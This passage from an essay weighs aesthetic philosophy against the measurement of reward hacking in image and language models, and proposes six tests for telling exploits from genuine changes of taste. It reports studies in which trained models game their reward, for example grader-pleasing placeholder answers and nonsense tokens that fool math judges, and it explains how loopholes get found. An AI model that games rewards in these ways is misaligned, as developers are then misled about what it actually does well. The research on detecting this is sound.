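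Learning also has drawbacks. The essay notes that difficult avant-garde art may take a couple of years of study to appreciate, and that it is then hard to separate the value of the art from the value of the preparation. Finer perception may even reduce pleasure. Some women have four types of colour receptor instead of three, and the essay suggests that they may see clashing patches where other people see a uniform field. A critic who can no longer enjoy a cheerful harbour may be in a similar position.

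Levinson also worries that if ideal critics share the same preferences, a person who becomes more like them loses a distinctive "aesthetic personality". He replies that critics can still have different favourites among works of equal value. Riggle objects that Levinson hasn't shown that such choices are part of anyone's aesthetic personality. But Riggle also doubts that the worry refutes the ideal, since we can have practical reasons not to pursue a correct ideal. Similarly, developers may have reason not to train every model on the critics' verdict even if the critics are right, because doing so would give millions of people the same style.

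### Disagreement without a mistake

Critics have less authority if two people can disagree about taste and both be right. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel defines the term as a case where one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks Picasso is better. Both have seen plenty of each artist's work and thought about it carefully, and neither would improve her view by changing it.

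A short argument seems to rule this out. Either Matisse is better than Picasso or he isn't. If he is, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken.

Kölbel rejects the solution that Olivia and Felicity are only reporting their own preferences and don't really disagree, because it ignores the difference between preferring a painting and being right that it is better. Someone might believe on Monday that Matisse is better, look at more paintings on Tuesday, and decide on Wednesday that Monday's belief was false, even though they did prefer Matisse on Monday. A rater can likewise say "I preferred the orange one, but it wasn't better."

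Another response is to insist that one of the two women is wrong, even though neither has reasoned badly or missed any evidence. Kölbel finds it puzzling that a flawless method could lead someone to a false belief. He instead makes truth relative to a perspective, so that a person is mistaken only if they believe something untrue from their own perspective. People can share a perspective on how many chairs are in a room but have different perspectives on whether sardines are tasty. This view requires giving up the idea that a claim about beauty is simply true or false, which many philosophers are unwilling to do.

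If Kölbel is right, Ana and Ben may both be correct about the turquoise harbours, and a critic's dislike of them doesn't show that Ana is mistaken. Anyone who alleges reward hacking then has to say whose perspective supplies the true reward.

Kölbel doesn't claim that every disagreement about taste is faultless. Someone who has forgotten what the actress Mai Zetterling looked like may wrongly believe that Grace Kelly was prettier, and could correct the mistake by looking at a photograph. Olivia and Felicity are faultless partly because they have looked and thought enough. A rater who chooses in five seconds may have done neither, so faultless disagreement applies to Ben's settled dislike of orange but not necessarily to every choice in a set of training data.

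### Expert taste and social position

In *Distinction*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1984) attributes expert taste to schooling and upbringing. He cites French surveys in which people's preferences in literature, painting and music closely followed their level of education and, to a lesser extent, their social origin. He argues that understanding a work of art takes a code that people learn at school or at home, and that those who learned it at home tend to experience it as a natural gift.

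According to Bourdieu, educated viewers learn to attend to form, while working-class viewers expect a picture to perform some function and judge it partly by whether it is agreeable or moral. Looking down on easy pleasures marks a viewer as superior to people who enjoy them. He writes, "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier". Art therefore helps justify social differences, whether or not anyone intends it to.

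Educated people learn to distrust the easy enjoyment that bright colours and pretty faces offer, so a researcher who calls these features a reward exploit may be expressing that training. Educated standards also change. Bourdieu cites the historian Michael Baxandall on the patrons of fifteenth-century Italian painters, who judged pictures partly by how expensive the colours were and valued gold and ultramarine most. Those patrons might have admired a deep blue harbour that a modern critic would find garish.

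But the origin of a taste doesn't show that it is mistaken, since mathematical ability also depends on schooling. Hume would expect good taste to follow education, because practice and comparison take time and access to art, and Bourdieu agrees that a viewer who hasn't learned the code misses much of what is in a work. Bourdieu's account is a stronger objection to relying on the critics' joint verdict. If critics agree because they went to similar schools, their agreement is weak evidence that a work would please anyone who looked at it properly. Agreement among critics trained in different traditions would be stronger evidence.

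### Trained and general readers of AI prose

An experiment with AI prose shows how far expert and popular judgements can diverge. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers received 20 samples of each author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the passage's content. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

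Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they chose the passage closer to the original author's style. The 28 writers served as trained readers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from Britain and the United States, recruited online.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the chance that a reader makes it divided by the chance that they don't. If readers choose the AI passage 58 percent of the time, the odds for it are 58/42, or 1.38, and the odds for the human passage are 42/58, or 0.72. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers prefer the human passage. These ratios can make a preference look stronger than it is, since a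 ratio of 5.42 corresponds to readers choosing the AI passage 70 percent of the time.

The table also gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement within a group of readers. It is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| AI text | Readers | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: share choosing AI | Quality: kappa | Style: odds ratio | Style: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
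| Prompted | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 8.16 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 | 16.65 | 0.26 |

Trained readers strongly preferred the human writers to the prompted models, while general readers mildly preferred the models. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, and general readers did so by a wider margin.

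The trained readers agree with each other much more than the general readers do. A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers shown the same pair would agree about 55 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Their average preference is still reliable because there were so many of them. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement because general readers' tastes are diverse. Carelessness could also lower agreement, but the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison and required everyone to explain their choices in writing.

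### Exploited readers or two legitimate tastes

Trained and general readers may have disagreed about prompted text because the general readers were fooled. The more strongly a detection program classified a passage as AI-written, the less likely trained readers were to choose it, and the number of clichés accounted for about 16 percent of this effect. General readers did not avoid such passages. In their explanations, trained readers often objected to the same phrases, such as an awkward metaphor about uncooked spaghetti.

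A phrase is a cliché only because many writers have used it, so people who have read less are more likely to find it fresh. This is Hume's point about comparison. A model trained on these readers' choices could raise its score with phrases they would tire of if they read more. That would be an exploit by the critics' standard, and also by the readers' own standard if they later rejected the phrases.

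The result could also reflect two legitimate tastes. The general readers had degrees, took some time and gave reasons, so they may just like smooth, ornate prose, and a taste for ornament is one of the differences that Hume calls blameless. The trained readers came from a small set of American programmes, which may have taught them all to dislike the same things, as Bourdieu would suspect. If so, their agreement about the spaghetti is weaker evidence than the key in the barrel, which didn't depend on anyone's schooling.

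The two interpretations differ over what would happen if someone pointed out the clichés to the general readers. Hume expects many people with a faint sense of beauty to enjoy a fine touch once another person shows it to them. The experiment didn't test this. It also didn't vary how the prompted models had been trained, so it can't show that training on raters' choices produced the clichés.

After fine-tuning, trained readers preferred the AI passages, which were also more popular with general readers. Popular appeal and expert approval can therefore go together, which makes it harder to argue that experts have refined taste and the public is gullible. The detection program flagged only 3 percent of fine-tuned passages as AI, compared with 97 percent of prompted ones, and clichés no longer reliably affected trained readers' choices. Given their new preference, these readers had probably been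 objecting to features of the prompted prose and not to AI as such.

The experiment did not compare fine-tuned passages directly with prompted ones. But if the Bradley-Terry formula holds and the human passages in both conditions were about equally good, general readers would choose the fine-tuned passage about 63 percent of the time and trained readers about 79 percent. This undermines the defence that the public likes the prompted style. General readers apparently liked it better than the human passages but would have liked the fine-tuned style more. The 57 percent therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned popular taste, since it is a modest success and a better result was apparently available.

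The estimate is rough because the fine-tuned passages covered only 30 of the 50 authors and all came from GPT-4o. Fine-tuning also taught the model to imitate authors whom critics already admired, without rewarding it for readers' choices, so training on popular choices might produce different prose. Because everyone judged short passages, the experiment can't show whether either group would tire of the style over a whole novel.

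### Whether correcting a popular style imposes a taste

Suppose a developer finds that most users like orange harbours, but considers such harbours vulgar and trains the model to make greyer ones. Users could fairly complain that the developer has imposed a personal taste on them. Bourdieu's account strengthens the complaint, because the developer may believe the change improves quality when it mainly reflects the developer's education. The complaint applies to milder measures too, such as a penalty for malformed limbs that also mutes the colours.

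The usual reply is that leaving a model's style as it is also favours a particular taste. Someone decided which raters to hire, what to ask them, how to record their votes and how far training could move the model from its starting point. Each of these decisions can change how the model's images look. The raters for HPSv3, for example, were accepted only if their choices matched those of artists, so expert taste had already influenced which popular preferences entered the data.

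This reply is right that developers have no untouched public taste to preserve, but it does not show that every intervention is equally acceptable. If most users prefer orange after seeing both versions, changing the default takes away what they prefer on the authority of a few people, who need a reason that the rest could accept. "This phrase turns out to mean nothing" is such a reason because any reader can check it, unlike "Educated people find this vulgar."

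In Hume's essay, a critic who approves of only one kind of writing is making an error, so the essay gives little support to a developer who wants all pictures to follow one refined style. On Levinson's answer, the developer would also have to expect users to enjoy the new style more once they were used to it. The developer can meet both conditions more easily if users can still ask for orange and get it.

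A developer may not have to overrule anyone. Both trained and general readers in the prose experiment preferred the fine-tuned passages to the human ones, so a developer could have replaced the clichéd style without choosing between the two groups. It is worth looking for an output that both groups like before deciding whose taste should prevail. There may be no such output for the harbours, since some people like orange. In that case the developer has to disappoint someone or offer more than one style.

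## Tests for an exploit without a ground truth

Before choosing between two groups' tastes, a developer should check that the drift is a matter of taste. Six tests can help, and none of them requires deciding whether the average rater, the reflective rater or the critic is right. Each test can raise a false alarm, by marking a legitimate change of style as an exploit, or produce a miss, by letting an exploit pass.

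Measuring how far a model's output has moved is a simpler test, but distance alone can't distinguish reward hacking from legitimate satisfaction of a preference. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue that a root cause of reward hacking is that an image model starts making pictures the reference policy would never have made. They reason that, under the training objective, the best policy only multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so a picture with probability zero should stay at zero. Practical training methods often drop this constraint. But Han and colleagues grant that moving outside the reference model's range can be an improvement if that model is weak. A model that has learned to make turquoise harbours has left its old range whether people love the pictures or hate them.

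### Fresh judges

A fresh judge is a person or model that scores outputs but supplied no training signal. The developer saves the policy at regular intervals, has the reward model and the fresh judges score each version, and checks whether the two scores keep rising together.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout* with language models that answer medical and science questions. During training, GPT-4o mini checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share it met. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to a separate set of questions, and the difference between their scores was the proxy-gold gap. In the main medical run, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent. It then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent, and the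 gap widened from 29 points to as much as 44. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The late answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists. Yang and colleagues credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who reported the same rise and fall for learned reward models in 2022.

Yang and colleagues say that their stronger judge is not ground truth, so they draw conclusions only from how the gap between the two judges' scores changes, not from its size. A judge that is always ten points too strict lowers its whole curve by ten points, but this can't make the curve fall while the other judge's curve rises. They concede that a judge whose errors change along with the policy could produce this pattern, so they also examined which criteria the two judges disagreed about and how the answers had changed.

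In matters of taste, a judge's scores can diverge in this way without any error. Suppose raters like a picture of a harbour best at saturation level 6, and a fresh judge likes it best at level 3. As training raises the level from 1 to 3, both scores rise. From 3 to 6, the raters' score keeps rising while the judge's falls, which produces the same curves as the medical run even though nothing has been exploited. The decline in PickScore that Liu, Yang and colleagues saw as their model drifted toward anime may be a similar false alarm, because PickScore was trained on other people's choices.

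A developer can guard against this by recruiting more raters than training needs and holding some back to judge the results. If these held-out raters reject the pictures from late in training, the reward model has mispredicted the taste of the group it was meant to represent. If only outsiders reject them, the two groups probably differ in taste. Either conclusion takes a fair amount of data, since telling a 55 percent preference from an even split requires about 400 independent comparisons.

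The test misses an exploit if the fresh judges share the reward model's bias. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS and ImageReward both generally give their highest scores to pictures of white people, so neither would expose the other's bias. Many automatic judges would also miss duplicated limbs. When Hong and colleagues compared clean and flawed images, the object detector Grounding DINO gave both the same score in 143 of 202 pairs, and the alignment scorer did so in 149. People are better at spotting such flaws. For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2026), Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson made sets of images that varied one quality at a time. People could easily judge every quality, but some, such as anatomical accuracy, were much harder for multimodal language models to learn.

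Model judges also tend to favor showy prose. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes an experiment in which Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, gave OpenAI's GPT models increasingly far-fetched versions of a simple text. The models consistently rated pseudo-literary nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. A developer who used one of them to check another model's prose for empty phrases would probably find nothing wrong.

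### Repetition

The repetition test measures how much of a style's initial advantage remains after people have seen many examples over several weeks. The examples should be different pictures, because that is how users encounter a style. A second group should see just as many outputs from the reference policy, since people may tire of any style.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial like this on styles of conversation, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to make some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was from 0 to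 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points higher in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers usually train on, systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of this warmth.

Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the warm versions' lost advantage therefore came from people getting used to the cold versions, and the rest came from people tiring of the warm ones. The warm versions were still ahead a month later, so first impressions had exaggerated the appeal of warmth but were right about which style people would prefer.

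What participants are asked also matters. Over the month, they became sadder about the conversations ending, and more quickly so with the warm versions, even though they enjoyed those versions less and felt less understood by them. A developer who measured only how much users wanted to continue would have concluded that the warm style was gaining appeal. The test should ask people how much they like the outputs instead of counting how often they come back.

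The evidence for pictures is mostly anecdotal. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters, who by 2025 said they were tired of AI images and bored by them. One said the images "all feel a bit too perfect" and were numbing after a while. But painters have professional reasons to be tired of AI images, and these painters were describing the sheer number of such images rather than comparing one style with another.

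Simple pictures may cause false alarms. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a theory in which repeated exposure first increases liking and then leads to boredom, possibly sooner for simple stimuli than for complex ones. A picture of a plain, cheerful harbour could therefore lose its appeal faster than an intricate one even if it isn't an exploit. An exploit can also pass the test because repeated exposure makes people like it more. Participants grew to like the cold chatbot over four weeks, and people might grow to like turquoise seas in the same way.

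### Disclosure

In the disclosure test, the developer tells raters which feature of an output raised its score and asks whether they stand by their choice. A similar group reconsiders without this information, because people often reverse slight preferences for no apparent reason. The result is the share of informed raters who withdraw their choice minus the share who do so in the other group. If 35 percent of the informed raters and 30 percent of the others withdraw their choice, the information accounts for only five percentage points.

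*Reappraising Abstract Paintings after Exposure to Background Information* used a control of this type. Because people might come to like paintings more just from seeing them repeatedly, the researchers had a separate group rate the same eight paintings over several viewings. However, they tested only information that might help someone appreciate a painting, not information that might make them doubt their own response to it.

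ImageReward offers a hint that disclosure might work. Before ranking images, its raters described them in writing and scored their quality. The resulting reward model favours attractive faces less than other reward models do, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* found that the bias disappeared when the model was given detailed captions. The paper suggests that the extra steps may have made raters take more time and concentrate on quality. But ImageReward's instructions also put less weight on personal preference, so the steps may not be the cause. Nobody told the raters what had swayed them, either.

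False alarms are a risk mainly because people can't fully explain what they like. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including stories, jokes and academic papers. They compared models that predict these judgements from written criteria with models that also learn directly from the texts. The criteria captured only 61 to 85 percent of people's shared preferences in the fields where they worked least well, which included creative writing. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the remainder, but they don't claim to have proved that it is tacit knowledge. They also found that the more a preference model emphasised written criteria, the less of this remainder it captured.

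A rater who learns that "stronger colours" earned a picture its score may withdraw a choice that also rested on things they can't name. *What is Good?* (2026) cites Wilson and Schooler (1991) as evidence that deliberation sometimes impairs aesthetic judgement. The wording of the disclosure could also affect the rater's answer. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines how beliefs about who wrote a text bias judgements of its style. It would therefore be better to tell raters "this picture has stronger colours" than "an AI made the colours stronger to win your vote", because the second wording invites them to object to the AI.

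The test can miss an exploit if raters don't believe the explanation. A rater who is told that a pretty face probably influenced their ranking may sincerely answer that they were looking at the lighting. To find out which one affected the ranking, the developer would have to change the face and keep the lighting the same.

### Isolated edits

An isolated edit changes one feature of an output and nothing else. The developer then measures how much the reward score and raters' choices change, and whether raters accept the feature as a reason for choosing. If the score rises but raters are indifferent, the reward model is wrong about their preferences. If the score and the choices both change and raters accept the reason, the reward model has learned their taste. If raters reject the reason even though their choices changed, the feature may be exploiting them.

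This test is needed because a drift usually combines several features. Suppose richer colour adds 0.85 to a picture's appeal on the Bradley-Terry scale and a third arm takes away 0.5. The net gain is 0.35, so 59 percent of fresh judges would choose the picture with both changes over the original. But about 62 percent would prefer the same colours without the arm.

In the study of attractive faces, the researchers edited one attribute of a face at a time and varied the captions given to the reward models. Attractiveness still raised the scores from all the preference models except ImageReward. Abdel Magid and colleagues similarly compared images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. VQAScore measures how well a picture fits its prompt. It scored white subjects above Black ones when the prompt was positive and below them when it was negative, and hardly any rater would accept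 race as a reason for that difference.

OpenAI's comparison of responses with and without goblins was a less controlled version of the test, because the responses could have differed in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in an otherwise identical response would have isolated the word's effect.

The editing tool can cause a false alarm because it may improve the light or sharpness of a face while making it more attractive. False alarms can also come from the way people give reasons. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay judges of prose often explained their choices by saying that a text "flows well" or was easier to follow, even though one of the imitated writers was David Foster Wallace, whose sentences are often very long. Such general reasons would leave out a particular metaphor even if it had properly influenced the reader. A developer who treated every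 unmentioned feature as an exploit would therefore wrongly flag many of the features that make prose good.

Isolated edits also miss overuse, as with the goblins, because each edit concerns only a single output.

### Requests for the opposite

When a user asks for the opposite of a feature, their preference for that output is not in dispute. The developer can request grey harbours, plain prose or cartoons, and count how often the unwanted feature still appears. The developer should also give the reference policy the same requests, to separate the effects of training from limits the model already had.

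Ban and colleagues built this comparison into their training after noticing that their model tended toward excessive photorealism, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. This is the reverse of the drift toward anime, and it is hard to detect from a single image. Their detector therefore compares each picture with one that a frozen copy of the original model makes from the same prompt, and penalises the policy if its picture has shifted toward photorealism.

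Guo and colleagues applied a similar test to emotions. They wrote 30 neutral prompts, inserted one of four emotions into each, and used the image-matching model BLIP to score how clearly the resulting face showed the emotion. DanceFlux, the version of Flux Dev trained further for general appeal, scored 0.27 for anger, 0.33 for fear and 0.36 for sadness, compared with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.48 for Flux Dev. For happiness, DanceFlux scored higher than Flux Dev, 0.61 to 0.50. DanceFlux could still draw expressive faces, so the failure was specific to emotions that most people find less pleasant.

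Comparing results with the reference policy can change the verdict considerably. In the study of attractive faces, the pictures SDXL-Turbo produced when prompted for an unattractive face already had a predicted attractiveness of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimising them for HPSv2.1 raised this to 0.69, so the reward accounts for only 0.20 of the final figure.

A request phrased as a negative may cause a false alarm. Guo and colleagues describe prompts such as "a bike with no wheels" as hard for image models, so a model that draws an orange sunset when asked for one with "no orange" may just have mishandled the negation. Asking for a grey sunset avoids the problem.

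The test misses exploits that affect only the default style. A request for a photograph would probably not reveal the drift toward anime that Liu, Yang and colleagues saw when prompts left the style open. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins. If a model obeys such an instruction, its users can avoid the habit, but an error in the reward may still have produced it during training.

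### Who gains and who loses

The last test measures individual preferences. Each person compares outputs from the trained and reference policies for many prompts, without knowing which is which, and does this again some weeks later. The developer records how often each person prefers the trained policy, what share of people prefer the reference policy, and whether each person prefers the same policy in both sessions.

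The second session is necessary because some people will appear to like or dislike the new style by chance. If everyone were indifferent and made 40 comparisons, the share of choices for the trained policy would still vary between people with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, but a person's first result would not predict their second. Dislike that persists in the second session reflects private taste.

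The prose experiments show that an average can hide disagreement between groups. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, experts preferred human passages to those from prompted AI models 82.7 percent of the time, while lay readers did so only 44 percent of the time. A panel with equal numbers of each would have chosen the human passages about 63 percent of the time, and a developer who saw only that figure would not have known that lay readers slightly preferred the AI passages. But a difference between groups does not show that individuals are consistent. General readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict, which could reflect stable private tastes or noise.

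If almost nobody gains, the test suggests an exploit. This would be a false alarm if the developer trained the model for a small audience, such as fans of a certain kind of horror comic, but tested it on the general public. The test can also miss an exploit that works on everyone. If all raters are drawn to attractive faces for a reason they would reject on reflection, nearly all of them will consistently appear to gain.

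### Three patterns and how they blur

Different kinds of drift should produce different combinations of results. An exploit of the reward model should please almost nobody, including the raters whose judgments the model was supposed to predict. A contested taste should please some people and displease others, and each person should react the same way when they return. An exploit of raters should please many people at first but lose its appeal after repetition and disclosure.

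These patterns overlap because a reward model can exaggerate a real preference, as in the example where it predicted that 99 percent of people would like the more saturated picture and only 72 percent did. Training that relies on the exaggeration exploits an error, yet most people still like the result. Checking whether almost nobody likes the pictures therefore detects only severe exploits. For milder ones, it is more informative to compare the share of fresh raters who prefer the new pictures with the share the reward model predicted.

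The repetition and disclosure tests may also conflict. A reader might enjoy the first goblin, tire of the twentieth, and still stand by the original choice after learning that the word had earned the score. The problem is then overuse, and the developer should vary the output rather than teach the reward model that goblins are bad. Conversely, someone might disown a Kinkade cottage as soon as they learn why it appeals to them, yet go on enjoying it for years. This looks more like embarrassment than exploitation. The case for calling an output an exploit of raters is much stronger if it fails both tests.

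The same drift can also satisfy a taste in some people and exploit others. Suppose 40 percent of people love saturated harbours and continue to, 30 percent like them at first but tire of them and regret their choice, and 30 percent never like them. In the first session, 70 percent are in favour, and a month later 60 percent are against. The 40 percent like the style as much as before, but the developer can't tell this from the averages and needs each person's record. The developer has no reason to take the style away from people who still want it.

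### Six cases

The table applies the tests to six drifts. D marks a result based on data, sometimes from an experiment that only approximates the test. P marks a prediction.

| Drift | Fresh judges | Repetition | Disclosure | Isolated edits | Opposite request | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated limbs | D: many model judges overlook them | P: people never liked them | P: nobody defends them | D: HPS is nearly indifferent | P: they still appear | P: almost nobody |
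| Drift to animation | D: PickScore stalls or falls | P: fans still like it | P: fans stand by it | P: the score rises | D: it appears when no realistic style is specified | P: some gain and others lose |
| Attractive faces | D: new raters favour them too | P: the appeal partly fades | P: depends on the question asked | D: preference scores rise | D: they replace unattractive ones | P: most people, at least at first |
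| Showy prose | D: general readers mildly favour it, trained readers don't | P: the appeal fades | P: readers disown empty phrases | D: GPT models rate it higher | P: plain prose is available | D: the groups differ |
| Goblin metaphors | P: a single one passes | D: complaints grow as they multiply | P: many readers stand by them | D: the reward usually rises | P: they mostly disappear | P: some gain and others lose |
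| Beauty against the prompt | D: judges who see the prompt notice | P: the user stays dissatisfied | P: the user rejects it | D: HPSv3 prefers happy faces to requested angry ones | D: it persists | P: not the person who asked |

The evidence for some of the entries marked D is weak. For duplicated limbs, it comes from pairs of different images rather than edited versions of the same image. For goblins and repetition, it is a growing number of reports from users and employees, and OpenAI itself calls the habit "delightful or annoying" depending on who you ask. The figures for showy prose are for prompted AI text in general, and showy phrases are only one feature of that text.

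Of the 36 entries, 15 rest on some data. Ten of those are for the fresh-judge and isolated-edit tests, which developers can largely automate. The tests for repetition and for who gains have only one each, and the disclosure test has none. These three tests need people to return or to reconsider, and without them it is hard to distinguish exploiting raters from satisfying their tastes.

A beautiful image that contradicts the prompt is a failure regardless of taste, because the user asked for something else. Duplicated limbs are a fault in any picture meant to look like a photograph, although training may not have caused them. Of the three, the drift to animation looks most like a contested taste, unless raters whose judgments were not used in training prefer the photographs.

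Whether attractive faces and showy prose are exploits remains an open question. Both appeal to many raters, and there is reason to suspect that some of those raters would change their minds, but nobody has asked them. The drift in faces may be reversible. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) tested 27 image systems with prompts that did not mention appearance, and 13 of them made faces more than one standard deviation more attractive than those in ordinary photographs. The difference has shrunk in newer systems, from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 of Midjourney to 0.36 in version 8, and three recent commercial systems show no difference or the reverse. These results don't show whether users are happier with the plainer faces.

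### Predicting which loopholes training will find

Testing every feature of a model's style in all six ways would be expensive, so it would help to know in advance which features training is likely to amplify. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, managed this for mathematics problems. They used language models as judges, which compared each answer with the correct one and decided whether to reward it. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a single curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the starting model produced each kind of nonsense (its propensity) and how often the judge accepted it as correct (the false-positive rate). The product is the loophole's exposure. Multiplied by the number of answers in a training step, it gives the expected number of rewards per step:

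expected rewards = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

With 256 answers per step, a phrase that appears in 2 percent of answers and fools the judge 60 percent of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A phrase that fools the judge 90 percent of the time but appears in only 0.5 percent of answers is rewarded about once. Training should favor the first phrase, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

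Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 training runs with a small language model and seven judges. The model exploited a loophole in 12 runs, and each time the first loophole it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting from the false-positive rate alone would have been right in 6 of these runs, and from propensity alone in 2. When the researchers blocked one loophole by rule and repeated four runs, their predictions were right in three.

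The method has limits even for mathematics. Exposure predicts only the first loophole, and in some runs another later replaced it. The researchers also had to teach the model to produce nonsense, because only 19 of 174,760 ordinary answers contained any of the 14 kinds they studied. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where a nonsense answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so had a larger effect on training.

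Half of the calculation can also be done for taste. A developer can easily sample the reference policy and count how many harbours have orange skies or how many stories mention echoes. The false-positive rate is harder to measure because it requires knowing which answers are wrong. For duplicated limbs, people can come close to this by marking them, as they did for Hong and colleagues. But a high score for an orange sky is a false positive only if orange skies are bad, which is what people disagree about.

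A developer could replace the false-positive rate with how much an isolated edit raises the score. The product would then estimate how strongly training will favour a feature, whether or not that feature is an exploit. By this estimate, a model would saturate its colours well before it started drawing second suns, because strong colours are common in its pictures from the start and second suns are very rare. Nobody seems to have tested this on images. If it works, developers could use it to choose which features to show to fresh judges first, while they can still change the reward.
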